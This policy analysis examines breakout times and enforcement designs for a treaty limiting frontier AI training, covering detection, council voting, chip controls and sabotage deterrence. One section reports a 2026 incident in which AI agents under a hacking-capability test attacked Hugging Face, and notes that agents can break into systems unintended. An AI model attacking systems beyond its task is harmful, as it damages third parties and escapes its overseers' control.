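How quickly a violator can finish determines whether a council has time for a second test, a review or even a vote. The IAEA has estimated how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into bomb components. No treaty body has made such an estimate for AI, and governments would first have to agree on what counts as finished.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty against AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring above 10²². They set the limits low because, they admit, nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model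 released in 2025, already took about four times the upper limit. A state that exceeded that limit would break the treaty but would not necessarily gain anything dangerous, just as Iran did not have a bomb when it first enriched uranium beyond 3.67 percent.

Breakout could mean that a state obtains a model that is dangerous in itself. A model is a file, so the state could hide copies that no inspector would find. Breakout could also mean that the state gains a lead that its rivals cannot close in time. How long either takes depends on how the state breaks the agreement.

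| Violation | What others could see | How long it takes | When others can no longer undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building an undeclared data centre | Construction, cooling equipment, power use, chip purchases | About four months at the fastest, often one to four years | Only after someone trains or runs a dangerous model there |
| Training above a compute limit | Power use and network traffic at monitored sites, much less elsewhere | Hours to months, depending on the number of chips | When the violator has hidden a copy of the model |
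| Secret research on more efficient methods | Leaks, researchers' movements, unusual small training runs | Unpredictable | When people outside the project know the method |
| Copying a finished model | An intrusion, or data leaving the site | Minutes to hours if nothing slows the transfer | Almost at once |

### Building a hidden data centre

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The fastest planned build of a site that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear power plant, would take 12 months. Both figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these sites. According to Quartz (2026), the 12-month plan is for Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

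Most builders are slower. The large sites that Epoch tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). For ordinary American data centres, *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports 18 to 24 months for the shell alone and an average wait of four years for electricity. A government in a hurry could skip the permits and take power from other users, but doing so in secret would be harder.

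Construction on this scale is easy to see from above. Epoch AI can get low-resolution satellite images about every three days, weather permitting, and usually assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. An observer who recognised the building when the roof was finished might therefore have five months before the chips were running, though the four-month record shows that some builders need less. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the organisation had located 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power by September 2026.

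Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would require monitoring any group of more than 16 H100s. To find groups between those two sizes, inspectors would have to rely mainly on sales records, informants and intelligence agencies.

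A violator might also use chips it had hidden before the treaty began, and construction time would then give no warning. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends a US–Chinese deal called Plan A to delay superintelligence until 2040. The discussion under the post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

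An undeclared data centre does no irreversible harm by itself. If inspectors find it before anyone has used it for forbidden work, they can have it shut down, and the violator loses its investment.

### Training, research and copying

Training time depends on the number of chips. The times below assume that an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its peak speed. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

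| H100 chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Real projects take longer because developers must prepare data, run trials and repair faults, and very large clusters are hard to use efficiently for small runs. Even so, a training run on 5,000 chips, housed in a building that satellites could miss, would cross the proposed limit in about six days. An agreement that allowed runs of up to 10²⁶ FLOP would be easier to protect against small hidden sites, but it would permit much more capable models.

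Detection can be fast at sites that inspectors already watch. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in simulations that a power meter outside the operator's control would catch most undeclared training within a day. If the violator needed 29 days to finish a training run, detection within a day would leave four weeks to stop it. A council might just have time to vote, but economic pressure would not have time to work. Inspectors on site could do more if the treaty let them switch off the power.

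Secret research has no comparable timetable. The amount of computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, according to a study that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and a project that needs 10,000 chips would need about 1,100 after two years. A single discovery can bring a larger reduction. The same study attributes a 7.2-fold reduction to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which equals about two years of average progress.

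Researchers can develop a new method without building anything that a satellite could photograph. Scher and colleagues would restrict such research and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. But once a method has spread, sanctions cannot make people forget it. A secret improvement also shortens the training time in every row of the table, and inspectors who do not know about it will overestimate how much time they have.

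Copying a finished model is the fastest violation. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could move it in about 13 minutes, and one a tenth as fast in a little over two hours. A careful thief might spread the transfer over weeks to avoid attention. Sanctions cannot retrieve the copy, but withholding chips could limit the damage, because the new owner still needs many chips to run the model on a large scale.

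### Gan's model of a pause

Gan treats breakout as the loss of a lead. Two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to stop developing more capable AI but continue research on safety. If one of them secretly resumes development, the other has to discover this and restart its own programme before it loses its position.

If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead. This is because the follower gets much of its progress by learning from the leader, and has less left to learn as it gets closer. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research closes an amount *a* of the gap each month, and diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods, closes a share *δ* of whatever gap *G* remains. The catch-up time is then

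*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*).

When diffusion initially matters about four times as much as the follower's own research, *T* is twice the original lead. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, whose figures are based on judgment rather than measurement.

During the pause, the gap in ability stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months but research capacity only every twelve, because additional chips bring diminishing returns. The later a follower starts cheating, the more computing power it has to close the same gap.

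| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Average time to detection that just deters the follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months |

The leader keeps its lead only if the detection delay plus the implementation delay (here, the time it takes to restart) is shorter than the catch-up time. A system that finds violations after ten months would be fast enough for a violation that began on the first day of the pause. It would be too slow for one that began a year later, because the follower would have overtaken the leader by the time the violation was found.

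The times in the last column are surprisingly long because Gan is calculating what would deter cheating, not what would interrupt it. In the example, each country values mutual compliance at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other fails to respond in time and 1.0 if the other responds and a race begins. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of a timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. When the follower needs 12 months, inspections that take 31 months on average to find a violation still have a 32 percent chance of finding it in time.

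Monitoring also has to be affordable. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing and will not spend more than that on inspections. At the price Gan assumes, spending 1.5 gives an average detection time of 18 months. With that average, the chance of detecting a violation before the follower catches up reaches 32 percent only if catching up takes at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

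If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8. After that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. An implementation delay of one month moves the last date for cooperation from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a delay of two months moves it to month 10.9. If a treaty made the injured country wait 65 days before restarting, as long as the Iran snapback procedure could take, about eight months of cooperation would be lost in this example.

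The only penalty in the model is that the other country restarts its programme, which is restoration in Iklé's sense. Collective sanctions could add to the violator's loss, so a lower chance of detection would deter it. But if the chance of discovery is 32 percent, a country that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of succeeding. To reduce that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, the countries would have to find violations after about five months on average. At Gan's price, this would cost each country more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

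### If Gan's assumptions fail

The month figures are not forecasts. Gan states that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, and the price of monitoring is also illustrative. The general finding that the time to respond shrinks during a pause depends on fewer assumptions, mainly that computing power keeps growing. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If the treaty stopped the growth, the catch-up time would no longer shrink, which is a strong argument for limiting the number of chips as well as their use.

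Gan's follower also has much less computing power than the leader. If it had equal computing power, was still six months behind and relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the assumed price, the two countries could never reach an agreement. At half that price they could, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months.

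If the countries are equal in ability as well, a secret advance puts the violator ahead immediately. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter a violation. If a violator instead needs a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds that close rivals are the most likely to race, although both will prefer to pause if they consider losing control over AI bad enough.

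China does not yet seem to be an equal rival in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. This compares only two sites, and China could make up some of the difference by spreading its work over many sites.

Being overtaken during a pause also may not be a disaster. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. The breakout matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead for something decisive, such as gaining a military advantage. If only the final result counts, the leader has more time than the table shows.

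Finally, the threat to restart may not be credible. In the risk scenario on which Gan bases the model, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would do better to keep waiting than to join the race, and the follower would know this. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation lasts only until month 10.4. Governments would therefore need a penalty other than restarting, possibly sanctions.

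### Two incidents in 2026

Gan assumes that every finding is true and immediately public. Two incidents involving AI systems suggest how long discovery and reporting can take in practice, although neither was a treaty violation.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI identified the likely source as its own agents, which had been taking part in a test of their hacking abilities, according to the company's technical report on the incident. Independent investigators published their accounts on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

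Nine days would be a small part of the months in Gan's model, but far too long to stop someone from copying a finished AI model or to interrupt a six-day training run. OpenAI also had its own records, whereas foreign inspectors would first have had to obtain them, and a government that had ordered the attack would have had reason to delay.

The second incident was the access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. The Australian government received a report of it 84 days later, on 10 September. The dates don't show how much of that time passed before anyone noticed the access. Under a treaty, an 84-day delay would use up more than two thirds of the time the fastest data-centre build takes, or almost half of the 5.74 months available after two years of Gan's pause, before the other stages of the response began.

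The two cases show that discovery by the developer and notification of a government can be separate steps. A power meter that raises an alarm within a day shortens only the time to discovery. Two cases cannot establish a typical delay, however, and both eventually came to light, unlike a well-hidden project.

### Months or weeks

The argument that ordinary diplomacy would be fast enough depends mainly on hardware limits. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about Plan A reports that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that ever larger AI projects need new data centres and chip factories, which take longer to prepare. If breakout takes years, governments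 can negotiate, refer the case to a council and tighten export controls, as they did with Iran.

So far the predicted slowdown has not been obvious at the largest sites. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre doubled every seven months, according to Epoch. But rapid growth at declared sites helps a hidden project only if the project can take some of the new chips.

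The opposing view is that AI systems will soon do most AI research themselves, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Scher and colleagues think this could produce far superhuman AI in "months or a few years". In Gan's main example, it takes 18 months of full-speed work to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The second half of that progress takes three months. By Gan's formula, the last fifth would take about three weeks, less time than the Security Council had under the Iran snapback.

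That three-week estimate assumes the project has all of the leader's computing power. In the same model, a hidden project with one percent of that power would work at a tenth of the speed and need about six months for the last fifth, even if its stock of chips kept growing. A breakout within weeks is therefore more plausible for a government that openly takes over its declared data centres than for one that works in secret. Inspectors would notice the takeover at once, but other states would have little time to respond.

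Forecasters disagree widely about how fast this stage would go. Gan cites forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model with medians ranging from 9 to 18 months. In the slowest tenth of outcomes, the stage takes at least 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast. No one has yet observed AI doing almost all AI research, so these figures depend on assumptions about how much each improvement helps with the next and how much more computing power it requires.

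The danger also depends on when an agreement starts. One Plan A author writes in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had automated much of the research. *AI 2040* would let computing power grow during the deal. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that this adds "dry tinder", because developers could quickly redirect the extra chips to forbidden work if the agreement collapsed.

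Agreements that rely on verification alone would become unstable if a short violation could bring a decisive advantage, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Scher and colleagues recognise the same problem in their proposal, which leaves existing chips in use under supervision. If states dismantled those chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the lawful uses of AI that depend on the chips.

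## Proposals for enforcing an AI agreement quickly

A violation of an AI agreement might leave weeks or months to act, but as of late November 2026 no international body was able to use that time. Governments had announced a crisis line, endorsed a voluntary declaration and imposed sanctions under their own laws. Researchers had proposed designs that go further and would give a suspected violator hours or days to respond.

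### What governments have agreed

President Trump and China's President Xi Jinping ended a two-day summit in Washington in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). They did agree to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also planned a dialogue on AI, which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

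The channel could save time in the first hours after an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack if AI agents got into sensitive systems. The article also quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the governments would define an "incident" and who would answer at each end. Without a clear definition, a government could use the line to explain a runaway hacking agent but not mention an unusually large training run. Even a well-defined channel would not give anyone the right to inspect a data centre or punish its owner.

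The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected any global regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. A day later Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) said the trip mainly produced agreements to keep talking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Outsiders could hardly verify such a promise, because it concerns who makes decisions inside a command post. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December.

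In November France led a voluntary declaration on AI safety. According to Global News, its endorsers include the governments of Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. The signatories promise to share more information, build "early warning systems" for serious incidents, and work on a public collection of risk assessments in a common format. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, agreed with the contents but said the declaration would never work without regulators to follow it up. The declaration could speed up detection, but it includes no procedure for ruling that a signatory has broken its promises and no penalty for doing so.

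Governments can already impose penalties under national law. On 19 October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets about Google's AI technology. An American law on intellectual property let it act alone, without a council. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge, and a week later it published draft rules for similar penalties, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). The rules would let the ministry bar a foreign company from investing in China or trading with it if the ministry found that the company had infringed Chinese trade secrets and threatened the national interest. Although the dispute was about theft rather than a limit on AI, it suggests that a great power accused of breaking an AI agreement might answer sanctions within days.

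Some researchers want to use the US–China dialogue to prepare for stronger measures. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends that the two governments jointly write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted in The Straits Times, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

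### A draft treaty with short deadlines

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Their draft sets up an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a technical body under a Director-General. Other states can join the treaty without a seat on the council. A complaint against a party would go through the following steps.

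| Step | Deadline | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The accused state acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | The accused state |
| It explains its conduct | 5 days | The accused state |
| The council calls for a challenge inspection | None | Every council member |
| The accused state admits the inspectors | 24 hours after the call | The accused state |
| The council finds a violation | None | Every council member |
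| The council calls for sanctions or the surrender of AI hardware | None | Every council member |
| A party takes "Protective Actions", up to military force | None | The acting party alone |

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for explanations. Scher and colleagues halved this and suggest that even five days may be too long. Even if the council decided at once, explanation and access together could take six days, about as long as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 5,000 chips. A state with credible information can save time by requesting an inspection immediately. The larger problem is that the council has no deadline for its decision, so it could spend a month deciding on an inspection that must then begin within a day.

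During the 24 hours before access, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. An operator could still stop a training run or delete its records within minutes, but removing thousands of chips would be harder. The draft requires any group of more than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, so finding such a group anywhere else would be evidence of a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what the chips had computed.

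The draft depends less on complaints at declared facilities. American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP in writing before it began, so either country could prevent a run by withholding its signature. In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately lower the limits on training or on unmonitored chips, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This power would not extend to penalties.

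### A council that the accused can block

All the council's members must consent to any active decision. If a third country hides a data centre, only the United States and China have to agree, which could be much faster than negotiation among the Security Council's fifteen members. But if the United States or China is the suspect, it can block the inspection, the finding and the sanctions. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the convention's Executive Council votes to stop it. In their version, an inspection needs the council's approval, and an accused council member gets a vote.

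If there are only two members, barring the accused from voting would leave the accuser to decide alone. That may be acceptable for an inspection. The INF Treaty and later treaties on long-range nuclear weapons gave each side a quota of short-notice inspections that the other could not vote down, mostly at sites named in the treaty. Scher and colleagues would limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. If each power could demand five of those without the other's consent, neither could block all inspections or use them for unlimited spying.

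Both governments would have reason to resist even that, because an inspector looking for undeclared chips might ask to enter a military base. Under the draft, the accused state also has to approve the inspectors, so it could cause delays by rejecting names. The draft provides for a list of inspectors that both sides had approved beforehand, which would help.

Findings and penalties are harder, because the accuser should not also be the judge. A larger council could leave these decisions to members who are neither accuser nor accused. The draft allows the council to grow, but each new member would receive a veto. If each member has a 70 percent chance of supporting action, as in the earlier voting example, a council of two acts 49 percent of the time and a council of five acts 17 percent of the time. If one of the five is the suspect and at least three of the other four must agree, the chance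 rises to 65 percent. Expanding the council therefore helps only if members give up their vetoes at the same time.

### Independent checks and self-defence

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to rely heavily on their own intelligence services. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered. The parties also promise not to obstruct each other's satellites and other remote surveillance, and to protect whistleblowers. A researcher could report a hidden project anonymously, receive asylum with their family, and ignore any contract that forbade the report. Either government could therefore learn without a vote that the other was cheating, but the council would still be unable to act on the information.

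In that situation, the draft's fallback is to allow Protective Actions. A state with credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the treaty may sabotage the work with cyber operations, seize the chips, or destroy the hardware by military force. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and why, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop when the threat has ended. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

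Oddly, these rules let one power attack a suspected site in the other's territory on its own judgement, but not inspect it without permission. The review would not correct a mistake, because the attacker could veto a finding against itself. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development above the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. The accuser therefore need not prove intent, but a government could use the presumption to justify force over a training run that was only slightly too large. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate should prevent this, but the attacker is the first to judge whether that requirement is met.

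Scher and colleagues base Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and governments have long disagreed about whether it also covers an attack that is only expected. Training an AI model is further removed from an armed attack than anything in that debate. Under the draft, the parties would promise each other not to treat such actions as aggression, but a state outside the treaty would have made no such promise.

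The authors reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty contains, and that a threat deters better when the rules are explicit. They also hope that the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling. These are reasonable answers if the suspect is a small country with a few known data centres. The threat is much less credible against a nuclear power, and carrying it out could start a war. An innocent state would have good reason to strike back, and a guilty one might do so to appear innocent.

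Military strikes may also miss the most important target. After the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, inspectors could no longer account for its highly enriched uranium. Similarly, an AI model could survive the bombing of a data centre if the owner had copied it to another site.

### Cutting off chips

Governments that control the supply of chips can act without a council. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne.

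Rented computing is the easiest part of this supply to withdraw, because the operator can close an account within hours. A ban on chip sales works more slowly, since chips already delivered can run for years. It would not interrupt a 29-day training run on chips the violator owned. A ban on chip-making equipment mostly reduces what a country can produce in later years, although it would disrupt factories sooner if their machines needed spare parts or foreign engineers.

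The United States cannot threaten to cut off chips that it already withholds from China. According to Bessent, the best Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200, and Chinese orders had been few because China was developing its own chips. An agreement with China would therefore have to restore some sales before it could use chip denial as a penalty. Those sales could then stop automatically after a violation, much as the Iran deal lifted sanctions that could later return. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, describes friction over the new limits, which suggests that such an offer would be politically difficult. The leverage may shrink anyway if, as Trump said in KJZZ's report, the Chinese would "make them themselves" without American sales.

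### Chips that need permission to run

Hardware locks would give other states control over chips after delivery. Scher and colleagues mention two kinds as options for a stricter treaty. One is a kill switch that would let the United States or China permanently shut off the other's large clusters. The other is a licensing system in which new chips would stop working unless several parties kept renewing their approval. Finke describes a similar arrangement in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Without such keys, he expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, because the material penalties would be minor.

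Under an expiring licence, the chips stop if the parties cannot agree to renew it, which reverses the usual default, as the Iran snapback did. An expiring licence also avoids the delay of writing sanctions into national law and waiting for them to hurt. The licence has to be shorter than the work it is meant to prevent. If a violator started a 29-day training run just after renewing a 30-day licence, the run would finish a day before the licence expired. With a weekly licence, the chips would stop about a quarter of the way through the run, if someone noticed the violation before the next renewal.

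Frequent renewals also create more opportunities for mistakes and blackmail. Suppose five states must all approve each month, and each wrongly refuses 1 percent of the time. The chance that an innocent country's chips run for a whole year without interruption is then 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent. If it took two refusals in the same month to stop the chips, the chance of a wrongful interruption during the year would fall to about 1 percent. But a violator among the five could then keep its chips running with the support of three of the other four states, instead of all four.

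No country has to face this choice yet. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners bypass remote controls. They propose keeping inspectors on site or switching the chips off until better designs exist. Even then, older chips without locks would remain a problem. A government would also hesitate to let foreigners stop computers that its hospitals and banks depend on. A great power would probably accept that risk only if its rival were equally exposed.

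Locks might also make withdrawal less attractive. Scher and colleagues want a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time. A government that has decided to race would probably refuse, and a lock would be one way to enforce the rule. Finke recommends only four months' notice, because the remaining signatories may have to respond quickly if a country outside the agreement begins to catch up. Most of the 86 international agreements in a survey he cites require longer notice.

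### Hostages, sabotage and audits

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposes a deal based on "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side's newest computers would be in places the other could reach, so a government that broke the deal could lose the computing power it meant to exploit. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could check what those companies were doing. Researchers would publish all their AI work, leaving less to gain from a secret discovery. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls joint regulation with China the "linchpin" of the plan.

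The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Destroying the computers would require no vote and might take only hours. But like the Iran snapback, it is too drastic for a small breach. A government that destroyed its rival's newest data centres over an unreported training run would end the deal and probably lose its own data centres.

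*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that even without a treaty, threats of sabotage can deter states from trying to dominate others through AI. Rivals could disable a state's AI project, starting with covert interference and moving on to open cyberattacks or the bombing of data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To reduce the risk of war, it recommends making clear which projects would provoke an attack and building large data centres far from cities.

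Nuclear deterrence has the advantage that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. An AI project becomes dangerous gradually, so rivals would have to guess when to act, and the project's owner might not know which step would provoke them. The threat also gives states a reason to hide their data centres or put them underground, which would make violations of any later treaty harder to detect.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield and colleagues, 2025) relies more on oversight. It proposes a conditional treaty under which developers could use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model only if they accepted audits of the model, its security and the company's management. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. The auditors would already know the project, so they could act quickly. But the host government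 would have to enforce the order, and if it wanted the project to continue, other states would again have to consider sanctions.

The table compares these designs. The times are rough estimates, except that the first one includes the deadlines in the draft treaty.

| Design | Who acts | How fast | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China together | One to two weeks if both agree promptly | An inspection or shared intelligence |
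| Protective Actions in the same draft | Any party | Hours to weeks | Evidence that the acting party finds credible |
| Conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues | A network of AI safety institutes | Days, if the host government obeys | Audits |
| Denial of chips and equipment | Supplier governments | Hours for rented computing, months or years for the rest | Whatever their national laws require |
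| Expiring licences for chips | The states that approve renewals | At the next renewal | No fixed standard |
| Plan A's compute destruction | Either side | Hours | A judgement that the deal has collapsed |
| Sabotage, as in Hendrycks and colleagues | Any rival state | Hours to weeks | Its own intelligence |

Most of the fast designs save time by letting fewer governments make the decision, with weaker evidence. Audits and on-site approval avoid this because inspectors collect the evidence before anyone breaks the rules. Both require the state to admit inspectors in advance, so they work only at sites it has declared.

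### One suspected training run

Suppose a state begins a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100 chips, in a building it describes as an ordinary data centre. The run takes 29 days. On day 5 another party notices unusual power use and complains. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets no deadline for several steps, so the table assumes two days for each council decision and three days for the inspectors to report. The last column shows a rule under which sanctions return 30 days after a complaint.

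| Day | Draft treaty | 30-day snapback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The run begins | The run begins |
| 5 | A party complains | A party complains, and the countdown starts |
| 6½ | The accused state has acknowledged the complaint | |
| 10 | It has given its explanation | |
| 12 | The council calls for an inspection | |
| 13 | The inspectors enter | |
| 16 | They report | |
| 18 | The council finds a violation and calls for sanctions | |
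| 29 | The run ends | The run ends |
| 35 | | The sanctions return |

The snapback would come six days too late to stop the run, even without the 35 days of preliminary talks that the Iran deal allowed. Under the draft treaty, 11 days of the run would remain after the council's decision. Governments could apply sanctions by day 19 if they had prepared them in advance, as the European Union had for Iran in 2025. But the violator would already have its chips, electricity and staff, so a trade embargo would deprive it of little it needed in the last ten days. The violation would end in time only if the violator's government gave in or someone switched off the computers.

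Requesting an inspection on day 5, without waiting for an explanation, would bring the finding forward to day 13. That would leave 16 days, which is still very short for economic pressure. If the chips needed a weekly licence, refusing the first renewal after the complaint could stop the run on day 7. If the run needed only 10²⁴ FLOP and used 10,000 chips, it would finish on day 3, before anyone complained.

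The timetable also assumes that the council agrees. If the accused state is one of the council's two members, it can refuse the inspection on day 12. The accuser then has 17 days to decide whether to act alone, with only the unusual power use and the refusal as evidence. In the earlier example of false alarms, one alarm flagged 18 cheating states and 49 innocent ones. If 90 percent of the cheating states and 30 percent of the innocent ones would refuse an inspection, only about 52 percent of the states that refuse would be cheating. Few governments would want to bomb a nuclear power's data centre on those odds.

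If inspections were routine and protected secrets well, perhaps only 10 percent of innocent states would refuse them. A refusal would then raise the estimated chance that a state was cheating to about 77 percent. A treaty could also impose a limited penalty for refusing, such as cutting off the state's access to rented computing and new chips until it let inspectors in. This penalty would not depend on a finding that the accused state could veto, provided that the treaty let an inspection begin without that state's consent.

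### Whether the case for rapid sanctions holds

The case for using rapid sanctions to enforce an AI agreement depends on four premises:

1. Other states can detect a serious violation before the violator reaches its goal.
2. They can establish which state is responsible.
3. They can agree on sanctions in the time that remains.
4. The sanctions can stop the violation in time, or the prospect of them can deter it.

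All four have to hold in the same case. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all four would hold about 41 percent of the time.

Detection is least certain when the violation is research. The draft would let officials lower the limits on chips if AI methods improved despite the restrictions, but that would help only for a while. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection, and inspectors would soon be looking for single machines. Detection is much more likely for projects that need a large data centre, so an agreement made early would be easier to enforce.

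Inspectors who find a run may not know who ordered it. A company might have hidden it from its government, or a customer in one country might have rented the chips in another. The 2026 incidents also showed that AI agents can break into computers without anyone intending it. A treaty can avoid much of this problem by making each state answerable for the chips on its territory. Scher and colleagues do this by requiring a party that discovers a forbidden run to report and halt it. Other states then need to know only where the chips are, and an innocent government can show good faith by stopping the run. A stolen model is harder to trace because there may be no building to inspect.

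Agreement on sanctions is easiest to imagine when the violator is weaker than the states that enforce the treaty. The United States and China could settle on a penalty and impose it through their control over chips, finance and trade. A likely obstacle is that either power may protect an ally, as Russia and China did in the Security Council. The parties could reduce that risk by agreeing on the trigger and the penalty when they sign the treaty.

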